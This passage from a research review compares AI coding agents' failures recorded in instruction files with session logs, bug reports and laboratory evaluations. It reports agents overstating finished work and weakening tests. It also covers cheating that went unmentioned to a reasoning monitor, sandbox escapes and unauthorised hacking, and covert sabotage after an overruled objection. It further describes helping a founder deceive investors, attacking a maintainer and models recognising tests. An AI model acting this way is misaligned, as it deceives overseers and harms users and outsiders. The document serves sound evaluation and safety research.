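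One safeguard is to read the whole instruction file as it stood before the edit and compare it with the code at that commit. For a rule about testing, the researcher can run the documented test command and see whether any tests run. If the file was wrong, the replay needs a third copy with the stale line corrected and the new rule left out. If the failure disappears in that copy, it counts as a problem the file caused.

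## Checking the files against session logs, failure records and bug reports

A replay can test only recorded failures. To find out how many failures never reach an instruction file, a researcher needs a record that also includes those for which nobody wrote a rule. The most direct record of this kind covers one person's private repository. Session logs and bug reports cover far more projects, but they don't show which failures led to a rule.

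### One developer's ledger

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, the source of the five replays, is based on a ledger of 118 agent failures, nearly all from six weeks in the autumn of 2026. Three agent tools worked daily in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, which holds his job applications, language notes and deadlines. His policy was to add a written rule or an executable check for every mistake that could plausibly recur, and to log the reason. He later compiled the ledger from commits, change logs, audit reports and his diary.

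| Response to the failure | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule, new or edited | 23 | 19.5% |
| Executable code, such as a hook or an automatic check | 38 | 32.2% |
| Direct repair with no new lesson | 57 | 48.3% |

Someone who read only the rule files would therefore find traces of at most 23 of the 118 failures. Reading the hooks, checks and scripts as well would raise that maximum to 61, about half.

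Despite a policy of recording lessons, a surprising number of failures had none. Much of this may come from October 14, when two audits of the whole repository found 38 stale statements, which he recorded as 35 failures. If he corrected all 35 without writing rules, then 27.7% of the other 83 failures led to written rules, the highest possible share with the audit day excluded.

| Category | Failures | Recurred | Did not recur | Unknown |
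|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Runtime or provider failure | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 14 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Synchronisation problem | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Rule violation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Secret or privacy risk | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Malformed output or crash | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
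| Total | 118 | 39 | 8 | 71 |

Of the 47 failures with a known outcome, 39 (83%) recurred, but this figure is too high because a recurrence counted immediately, while a failure counted as not recurring only after seven days without another. Any failure of the same kind also counted as a recurrence, so two unrelated stale statements would qualify. The 35 stale-documentation failures with unknown outcomes are probably the ones from October 14, the day before the cut-off.

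Two language models did the initial coding. They agreed well on the type of fix (a kappa of 0.89), less well on the category (0.65) and least on recurrence (0.56, on a sample of 30). The second model read summaries written by the first, so a mistake in a summary could have caused the same error in both sets of labels. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi settled the disagreements himself and found no errors in 30 entries he checked by hand.

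He also designed the system, wrote most of the fixes and decided what to log, so another person might have produced quite different numbers. Stale documentation is probably more prominent in a repository made up mostly of documents than in a software project. The log also leaves out minor mistakes that he corrected in chat without recording.

Even a deliberate search for failures finds only some of them. In a test of the audit on 47 known stale statements, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half per run, and 12 went undetected in all nine runs across three models. A hook that works also removes the need for a rule. In 74 logged sessions, one hook blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete a folder and its contents. Some of the blocked commands may have been legitimate, but any that were mistakes did no damage that would have prompted a new rule.

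### What developers object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, dated September 2024 to April 2026. The developers had published their chat histories or opted in to public logging. A failure counted only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work in the conversation.

GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half, most often because the log didn't contain enough evidence for them. Two people reviewed a sample of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% of it genuine. An episode could have more than one symptom, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

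| Symptom | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Reporting its own work inaccurately | 22.6% |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosing the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Going beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Running malformed commands or tool calls | 2.9% |

In most episodes (90.5%), the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting Git history and deleting uncommitted work. These figures are rough, because the model's severity labels matched the human reference labels only 64% of the time. Only 9.3% of episodes had a visible resolution in the conversation, and in 91.5% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected.

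A file history could easily miss the most common symptom. If an agent breaks a rule already in the file, the developer has nothing to add except perhaps stronger wording. If the developer stated the constraint only in chat, they may later add it to the file, but the study doesn't show how often this happens.

Failures also tended to persist. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Some projects are harder for agents than others, which would explain part of this difference. When two sessions in a row had episodes and the first included malformed commands, these were about four times as common as usual in the second. This was the largest increase for any symptom. Malformed commands are rare overall, but a rule could easily prevent many of them, for example by naming the project's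 shell.

The failure rate depends heavily on how failure is defined. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-chat* that users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts in Claude Code sessions. Tang and colleagues found only 0.051 episodes per user message in their command-line sessions, most of which came from an earlier release of the same dataset. Both figures can be right despite the tenfold gap, because Baumann and colleagues count every correction, rejection, failure report and interruption, while an episode can cover several messages about one breakdown and has to pass the evidence check.

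### Failures that developers don't mention

A developer may delete bad code without telling the agent. In the SWE-chat data, people removed 29.8% of agent-written lines before committing the rest. Some of those lines were probably abandoned experiments rather than mistakes, but a study of complaints would miss any mistakes among them.

Security flaws are easier to overlook. Baumann and colleagues ran a code scanner before and after each commit. It found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.12 in commits written by people. Scanners raise false alarms, and people may give agents different kinds of work, so the difference isn't entirely due to the agents. But the scanner doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, and its results support the suspicion that security failures are more common than the number of rules about them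 suggests.

Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, looked for misbehaviour by an internal coding assistant that thousands of developers use at Meta. They studied hundreds of sessions that users had marked "Dislike", defined four kinds of misbehaviour, and used a language model as a classifier to find them in about 43,000 sessions from five weeks of ordinary use.

| Misbehaviour | Share of sessions |
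|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 16.0% |
| Repeatedly failing to use a tool correctly | 14.0% |
| Making changes that nobody requested | 6.6% |
| Getting stuck in a loop | 5.2% |
| Any of these | 29.2% |

The classifiers had to be right in at least 80% of the cases they flagged. If exactly 80% were right, the classifiers correctly found misbehaviour in about 23% of all sessions. The paper doesn't report how much they missed. The categories came from sessions that users disliked, so a kind of failure that users never notice would have no category.

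*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) released 635,886 sessions from public projects, covering 363,624 tasks in 40,565 repositories. GitHub displays these logs for agents that run on its own servers, so the researchers didn't need developers to opt in. They also kept sessions that ended in an error and those whose pull request nobody merged. A researcher could use the logs to measure how often a failure occurs per task, which is impossible with instruction files alone.

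The dataset doesn't have failure labels yet, but its session records could be used to find failures. About 42% of sessions began with a comment or review on a pull request, and many of these comments and reviews were probably requests to correct the agent's earlier work. However, nearly all the sessions used Copilot, and the model is unknown for a quarter of them.

### Rare and severe cases

Some failures are too rare to study in a sample of sessions. In Tang and colleagues' data, damage that is hard to reverse occurred about once in 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a researcher would need some 5,600 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Public bug reports are a quicker way to find such cases.

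*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, including 205 GitHub issues. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness. In typical incidents, agents overwrote source files, deleted personal documents or exposed credentials. Among the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss that nobody could fully undo.

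In the session logs, by contrast, only 11 of 1,372 damaging episodes (0.8%) were hard to reverse. People are far more likely to publicly report a lost drive than a broken build, so the 40% is weak evidence of the usual outcome. Claude Code appears in 97 of the public reports and Codex in 61, but this doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because the reports don't include how many tasks each agent did.

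Bug reports also favour failures that people notice. In 83% of the reports that showed when the user became aware of the harm, the user noticed immediately. The true share must be lower, since a user who never notices can't file a report. The 8% of cases in which the user remained unaware came from security researchers.

Some of these incidents would leave no new rule, because the instruction already existed. In 56 of the 290 reports, the agent didn't follow an instruction it had received. In half of those, the tool had dropped the instruction while shortening a long conversation. Repeating it in a file that the tool reloads might help, but a researcher who saw only the new line wouldn't know that the developer had already given the instruction.

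### How the records compare

Developers can learn about a failure long after the session ends. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, seven of the first 18 rules came from human reviewers, four from automated review tools, four from the team's own analysis and three from errors in production. A study of complaints made during sessions would probably have missed the production errors, so instruction files can record failures that are absent from much larger collections of logs.

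| Record | Who notices | What counts as a failure | Amount of work known? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Developers, reviewers and automatic tools | A mistake worth a rule | No | Repairs without a rule |
| Ledger | One user and his audits | A mistake that left a written trace | No | Corrections made only in chat |
| Tang and colleagues | The developer during the session | Something the developer objects to | Sessions and messages | Silent repairs and later discoveries |
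| Nanda and colleagues | A language model | Four kinds of misbehaviour | Sessions | All other kinds |
| Richards and colleagues | Nobody yet | The researcher decides | Tasks and sessions | Private projects and local agents |
| Bug reports | Users and security researchers | Harm or a flaw worth reporting | No | Minor and unnoticed failures |

The most common categories also differ, though partly because each study divides failures in its own way. For the bug reports, the table shows only mistakes by the model.

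| Record | Most common | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki's census of files | Checking work before declaring it done (49.7% of repositories) | Writing tests (48.2%) |
| Ledger | Stale documentation (40.7% of failures) | Wrong facts (16.9%) |
| Tang and colleagues | Breaking a constraint (38.3% of episodes) | Misreading intent (27.0%) |
| Nanda and colleagues | Not following instructions (16.0% of sessions) | Failing to use a tool (14.0%) |
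| Bug reports | Pursuing the wrong goal (26.2% of reports) | Exceeding the intended scope (17.2%) |

Both session studies found that ignoring instructions is the most common failure. One relied on complaints from developers who publish their logs and the other on a classifier at a large company, so a shared method is unlikely to explain the agreement.

The files also match the sessions fairly well on unchecked work. Agents misreported the state of their work in 22.6% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, often by claiming success too early. Checking work first is the most common specific subject of the rules in the files. Many developers therefore actually have the problem these rules would address, even if some wrote them as a precaution.

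Commands are a common topic in instruction files, but malformed commands are rare in session logs. In the edits that Shanto and colleagues analysed, developers added 959 headings on building, running and installing software, more than on any other topic. Malformed commands appear in only 2.9% of Tang and colleagues' episodes. Most of the sections under those headings supply facts rather than correct a mistake. They may also prevent malformed commands, which would keep those failures out of the logs. When a topic is common in files and rare in sessions, the instructions on it could therefore be effective or unnecessary, and comparing rankings can't show which.

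Stale documentation is the most common problem in the ledger, but neither session study has a category for it. A developer who asks for a bug fix has little reason to check whether a guide elsewhere in the repository is still accurate, while the audits looked specifically for outdated documentation.

### How many failures reach a file

The ledger's 19.5% is the only direct estimate so far, and it applies to failures that one person noticed and logged. Suppose that he noticed 70% of all failures and logged half of those, and that unlogged failures never led to a rule. These two shares are invented, but they show how quickly the total falls:

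$$0.70 \times 0.50 \times 0.195 \approx 0.07$$

About 7% of failures would then have led to a written rule. The figure for other developers could be higher, because many would write a rule where Hassanzadeh Aliabadi wrote a check, or lower, because few have a policy of recording every lesson.

Repeated mistakes reduce the number of rules further. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found 142 cases in which one user corrected something the agent had done during two months of sessions. They condensed 123 of these into 29 rules for an experiment, about four corrections per rule. So even a user who wrote down every lesson would have far fewer rules than failures, although an effective rule would have prevented some of the repeats.

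Comparing averages from different studies doesn't narrow the estimate. Tang and colleagues found 9.8 episodes per repository, while Cai and colleagues' data are consistent with anywhere from 0.6 to 19 corrective changes per project. There could therefore be anywhere from 0.06 to about 2 corrective changes per episode.

A better approach is to link failures and rules within the same repository. SWE-chat suits this because it connects each session to its commits. A researcher would take the failures in sessions from projects with an instruction file and check whether anyone added a rule against each failure within, say, 30 days. Some projects would have added the same rule anyway, so the researcher also needs similar projects where that failure didn't appear in the logs. For each kind of failure,

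$$w \approx \text{share adding the rule after the failure} - \text{share adding it without the failure}$$

where $w$ is, as before, the chance that a noticed failure ends up as a rule. If 12% of projects added a rule after a false claim of success and 4% added one without it, $w$ would be about 8%. If the shares for faulty code were 3% and 1%, $w$ would be 2%. Rule counts would then overstate false claims fourfold relative to faulty code, and a researcher could correct for that. These numbers are invented too. Measuring a true $w$ of 10% to within two percentage points would take about 860 failures of each kind.

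This calculation starts from failures that the developer noticed. To estimate how many went unnoticed, the researcher could run classifiers like Meta's on the same sessions and count how many of the detected failures the user commented on.

Researchers can also trace a new rule back to the session that prompted it. This is easiest when a developer complains and the agent then edits the instruction file itself, because the complaint and the edit are in the same log. Researchers could search for such cases in AgentLogs, which has 28 million tool calls, including file edits. Shanto and colleagues found that 48.2% of edits to Copilot's instruction files closely followed a failed or heavily reviewed pull request. Researchers could use the logs to check how many of those edits addressed the failure.

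The dataset doesn't include the commits and often lacks the instruction file that the agent received, so the researcher would have to fetch both from GitHub. If no session matches a rule, the developer may have written the rule as a precaution, or in response to a failure in a tool that nobody logged.

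## How the files compare with laboratory evaluations

Instruction files, session logs and bug reports record whatever work people happened to give their agents. In a laboratory evaluation, researchers write the task, choose the model and its tools, run the task many times and count how often the agent misbehaves. They therefore know the number of trials, which no file history contains, and they can stage emergencies that would be too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

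### What each kind of evidence supplies

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), a set of case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog, includes a scenario in which an agent works on a fictional research project at an AI company. The agent has objected to an experiment, the project lead has overruled the objection, and the experiment will start that night. An auditing program ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and GPT-5.5 then classified each transcript by outcome, such as covert sabotage or compliance. Every model faced the same situation, and researchers can change one detail to see whether the behaviour changes. A replay applies the same design to a single recorded failure.

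But Lynch and colleagues had to imagine a setting where a failure would matter, simulate it, and revise the simulation until something interesting happened. They warn that a low failure rate for one model may only mean they haven't found the version that would make it fail. A researcher would be unlikely to invent the web client missing from a security allowlist, a failure that a team discovered by using an agent for work it needed done. The resulting rule also shows that people who had to deal with the mistake thought it worth a line in every later session, which is a judgement a test can't supply.

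Unexpected failures also occur in laboratory evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online.

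Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch containing the fourth case, which staff came across in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. These searches were much like mining instruction files, except that Anthropic had the transcripts themselves and didn't need anyone to have written down a complaint.

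### Overstating finished work

About half of the repositories in Zarzycki's census have rules on verifying work before declaring it done. Laboratories publish results on honesty in system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in testing. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows are false.

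In that test, someone other than the model suggests the falsehood, while the rules in the files address falsehoods that the agent volunteers, such as reporting success without running the tests. A model could get better at avoiding one kind of falsehood without getting better at avoiding the other.

Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is closer to the developers' complaint. Its author, who works at an AI safety organisation and mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes agents that skip the harder parts of a large task and then hand over a long list of what they did. When Opus 4.5 had to reproduce a published paper's results, it often left out substantial parts without saying so. When asked directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

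The author found this behaviour much worse than Anthropic's system cards had suggested. One reason is that the author gives agents unusually hard tasks and has them run on their own for unusually long periods. The author also suspects that Anthropic has fitted its models too closely to its own metrics, but thinks these two reasons don't explain the whole gap.

The essay is based on one person's experience and has no counts. Still, Tang and colleagues often found the same problem in public session logs, so it isn't confined to unusual uses. On this behaviour, the files match the practitioner's experience more closely than either matches the essay's account of the system cards.

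The author gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be a leading obstacle, but expected similar behaviour to persist in work that is very hard to check. File histories could test the first part of this forecast. If that part is right, projects that begin using agents in 2027 should add verification rules less often than earlier projects did. The rate would also fall if agents had become better at making unfinished work look finished, so laboratory evaluations would be needed to interpret a decline.

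### Gaming tests

Only about 1.9% of the files in the census forbid loosening or removing tests. Laboratories study the wider problem of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the intended task.

Researchers can catch cheating by setting an impossible task, which a model can pass only by cheating. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, lists a section on impossible tasks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, once set such a task by accident when it misconfigured a security evaluation. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its cheating monitor may miss some cases.

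A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss cheating that the model doesn't mention, as a training accident at Google illustrates. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the course of training, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cheats that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

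If the amount of cheating rose in step with its signs, 100 cheats at the start would correspond to 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Cheats not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All cheats | 100 | 126 |

Cheating had risen by a quarter and unmentioned cheating had quadrupled, but anyone who counted mentions of cheating would have thought it had fallen by more than half. The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

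Instruction files have a similar weakness, because the 1.9% figure can't show whether agents seldom weaken tests or developers seldom notice when they do. Researchers can find out by giving agents impossible tasks, at least for the models and tasks they try.

### Acting without permission

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that in controlled tests the model was less likely to leave its sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox to see whether models would exploit it. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for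 Mythos 5, released in June, and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

The drop from 39% is too large to be chance if the test had more than a few dozen scenarios. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is negligible, and Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to detect it reliably. Neither percentage is a rate for ordinary work, where most tasks don't involve a flaw in the sandbox.

An agent that borrows a credential from another folder usually finishes the task, and the code looks the same as it would have otherwise. An ordinary developer might therefore never learn that this had happened, or write a rule against it.

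Anthropic also monitors real use. According to the Mythos 5.1 card, one group of problem actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model took them to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in a session. If a session had 200 and the problems were spread evenly, the limit per session would be

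$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{200} \approx 2\%$$

The 200 is invented, but the calculation shows why a rate per completion looks so much smaller than one per session or per project.

Agents have sometimes harmed outsiders during laboratory evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a security evaluation in which agents had internet access and, in a few runs, went beyond their task by taking sustained action against real people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that UK AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute paused its riskiest evaluations until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time.

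Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to describing such agents as rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, adding that the label can hide the human decisions behind an incident. Her objection fits Anthropic's four cases well, because the instructions had told Claude that nothing it could reach was real. It fits UK AISI's less well, since the agents went beyond what the institute had asked for. When a stale instruction file misleads an agent, researchers also have to ask how much of the failure comes from human decisions.

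| Behaviour | In instruction files | In laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating finished work | 49.7% of repositories have rules on verification | Mythos 5.1 agrees to state falsehoods more often than recent Claude models |
| Gaming tests | About 1.9% of files forbid loosening or removing tests | In one small training run, unmentioned cheats rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all cheats |
| Acting without permission | 10.2% of files with code review rules address scope | Mythos 5.2 went outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, and Mythos 5 in 39% |

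These percentages measure different things, so they don't support ranking the behaviours. Both kinds of evidence show that all three behaviours occur. They differ most on test gaming, which developers easily miss.

### Behaviour that leaves no rule

An instruction file won't record harm that its owner wanted. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who is closing his company. At his request, it tells 11 investors that $180,000 remains to be distributed, although a note from the company's lawyer says to wait for her approval. It later drafts a reply to a suspicious investor, omitting a $35,000 payment to Marcus, and then removes the payment from the accounts file. It refuses only when he asks it to rewrite the board minutes.

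The refusal is the only part of this that Marcus has reason to correct. In a different run, GPT-5.5 discovered the fraud, told the lawyer, and warned the investors after Marcus had told it to stop. That might well have prompted a rule such as "Never contact anyone without my approval". A researcher who found that rule would record that an agent had exceeded its authority, but wouldn't learn about the fraud.

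In one run of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros, let the experiment run for three hours and reported that it had completed successfully. The model admitted the change only when the project lead asked specific questions before release. Over its 20 runs, it interfered 19 times, 11 of them covertly. If a real team had written a rule after each interference the agent disclosed, its instruction file would cover eight of the 19.

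Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. In more than a third of all 240 runs, a model interfered openly, blocking or altering the experiment without permission but telling the team. These rates are rough because each model had only 20 runs. Gemini acted covertly in 11 of its 20, which is compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 74%, and a model with no covert cases could still act covertly in up to 14% of runs.

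Sometimes an agent harms someone who doesn't own its instruction file. Lynch and colleagues mention a real incident in which a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, and the agent published an attack on him to make him change his mind. The maintainer can write rules for matplotlib's repository, but the agent's owner controls its standing instructions and may not have objected to the attack.

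### When the model suspects a test

A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Help Net Security reports that the released model voices this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

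Suppose researchers ran 1,000 tests on such a model and saw no misconduct. Taken at face value, the result would rule out misconduct rates above 0.3%. If only the 40 tests in which the model wrote nothing about being tested counted, it would rule out only rates above about 7%. Even those 40 might not be safe to count, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

But a model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave well. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sabotage scenario might be an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The numbers are too small to show an effect in either direction, and Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that the model sabotaged the experiment because it recognized the scenario as fictional. For their main example, they chose a run in which the model didn't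 state any suspicion.

Another response is to make the tests more realistic. Several models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did little better than chance at telling carefully built coding simulations from real Claude Code sessions. But models have improved since then, and the 96% figure comes from a much newer one.

Failures recorded in instruction files happened during real work, whether or not the agent believed it was being tested. This is probably the files' biggest advantage over laboratory tests. The files still miss misconduct that an agent successfully concealed.

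### What passing the tests can rule out

Even a test that a model doesn't recognise becomes less informative if the developer uses it during training. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that one system card describes running the same evaluations on many versions of a model and using the results to guide training. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes most tests is bound to release one that does, so the results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in situations the tests don't cover. The Redwood author's suspicion about Anthropic's metrics is a practical example of this concern.

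In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that harm from known misalignment was likely to be low. Anthropic listed as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. In October, METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment and agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on their safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

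METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. That matters because the reason METR relied on most will weaken as capabilities grow. Better monitoring could in principle take its place. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind UK AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

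Instruction files can't fill this gap, because they record known failures, mostly with limited damage, while METR is concerned about severe misconduct that nobody has found. They do provide independent evidence. METR thought worse of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, and most outsiders can't see those examples. Anyone can read a public repository, and the developers who write its rules have no stake in how a model scores.

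### Turning a rule into a test

Google has taken a step towards tests based on real work. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes evaluations built on the company's own alignment research code. Each is a honeypot, a situation that gives the agent an opportunity to misbehave, here by undermining the safeguards that oversee it. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. The code in these honeypots is real, but the researchers still chose which kind of misbehaviour to look for, and rules from public files could help with that choice.

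For the bug report about Claude Opus weakening and deleting unit tests, a corresponding rule might be "Never weaken or delete an existing test to make it pass". To test for this behavior, a researcher would first need a definition that a program can check. The program keeps a copy of the original tests and runs them on the agent's finished code. If the code passes the agent's version of the tests but fails the original version, the agent has changed what the tests require.

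The researcher then needs tasks that tempt the agent to cheat. Real bugs from public repositories would make these tasks realistic. In half of them, the researcher could add a test that contradicts an existing one, so that no honest fix can pass both and the right response is to report the conflict. A few other tasks should ask for a change that makes an old test wrong. Otherwise, an agent that never edited tests would get a perfect score.

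What the agent tells the user also matters. Lynch and colleagues' separation of covert from disclosed interference carries over easily, and for runs in which the agent doesn't fix the bug it gives four outcomes:

| | Final message discloses it | Final message doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent weakened a test | Open overreach | Concealed cheating |
| Agent left the tests alone | Honest report of failure | Overstated work |

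The researcher could save the agent's final message and then ask, "Did you change any tests, and did you finish everything?" Both the Redwood author and Lynch and colleagues saw models admit, when asked directly, what they had left out of their reports. If an agent admits omissions only when asked, a developer can add a question to the routine, but an agent that denies them needs a different remedy.

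The researcher would run each task with and without the rule in AGENTS.md, and place some temptations late in long sessions, where McMillan found that agents followed an instruction less often. Running forty tasks five times each would take 200 runs per model for each version of the file, and cost about $230–270 at the price Gloaguen and colleagues paid per task. Lynch and colleagues consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but too few to rank models. The researcher should also report separately the runs in which the model mentions a test.

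Mined rules could also help the judges. The Redwood author found that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating unless their instructions named the type to look for. The tricks that developers have forbidden would make a good starting list of types to name. Because developers keep adding rules, researchers could also keep writing new tests, which would reduce the problem of models trained to pass the old ones. They would have to keep those tests private, since the rules are public and may end up in training data.

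The results would in turn help to interpret the files. If current models often weaken tests when no rule forbids it, a rule against it addresses a real tendency, even in projects that never recorded an incident. If few projects also have the rule, developers are probably missing most cases. To estimate how many they miss, researchers would also need to know what share of ordinary tasks give agents the same incentive, and they could look for such tasks in session logs.
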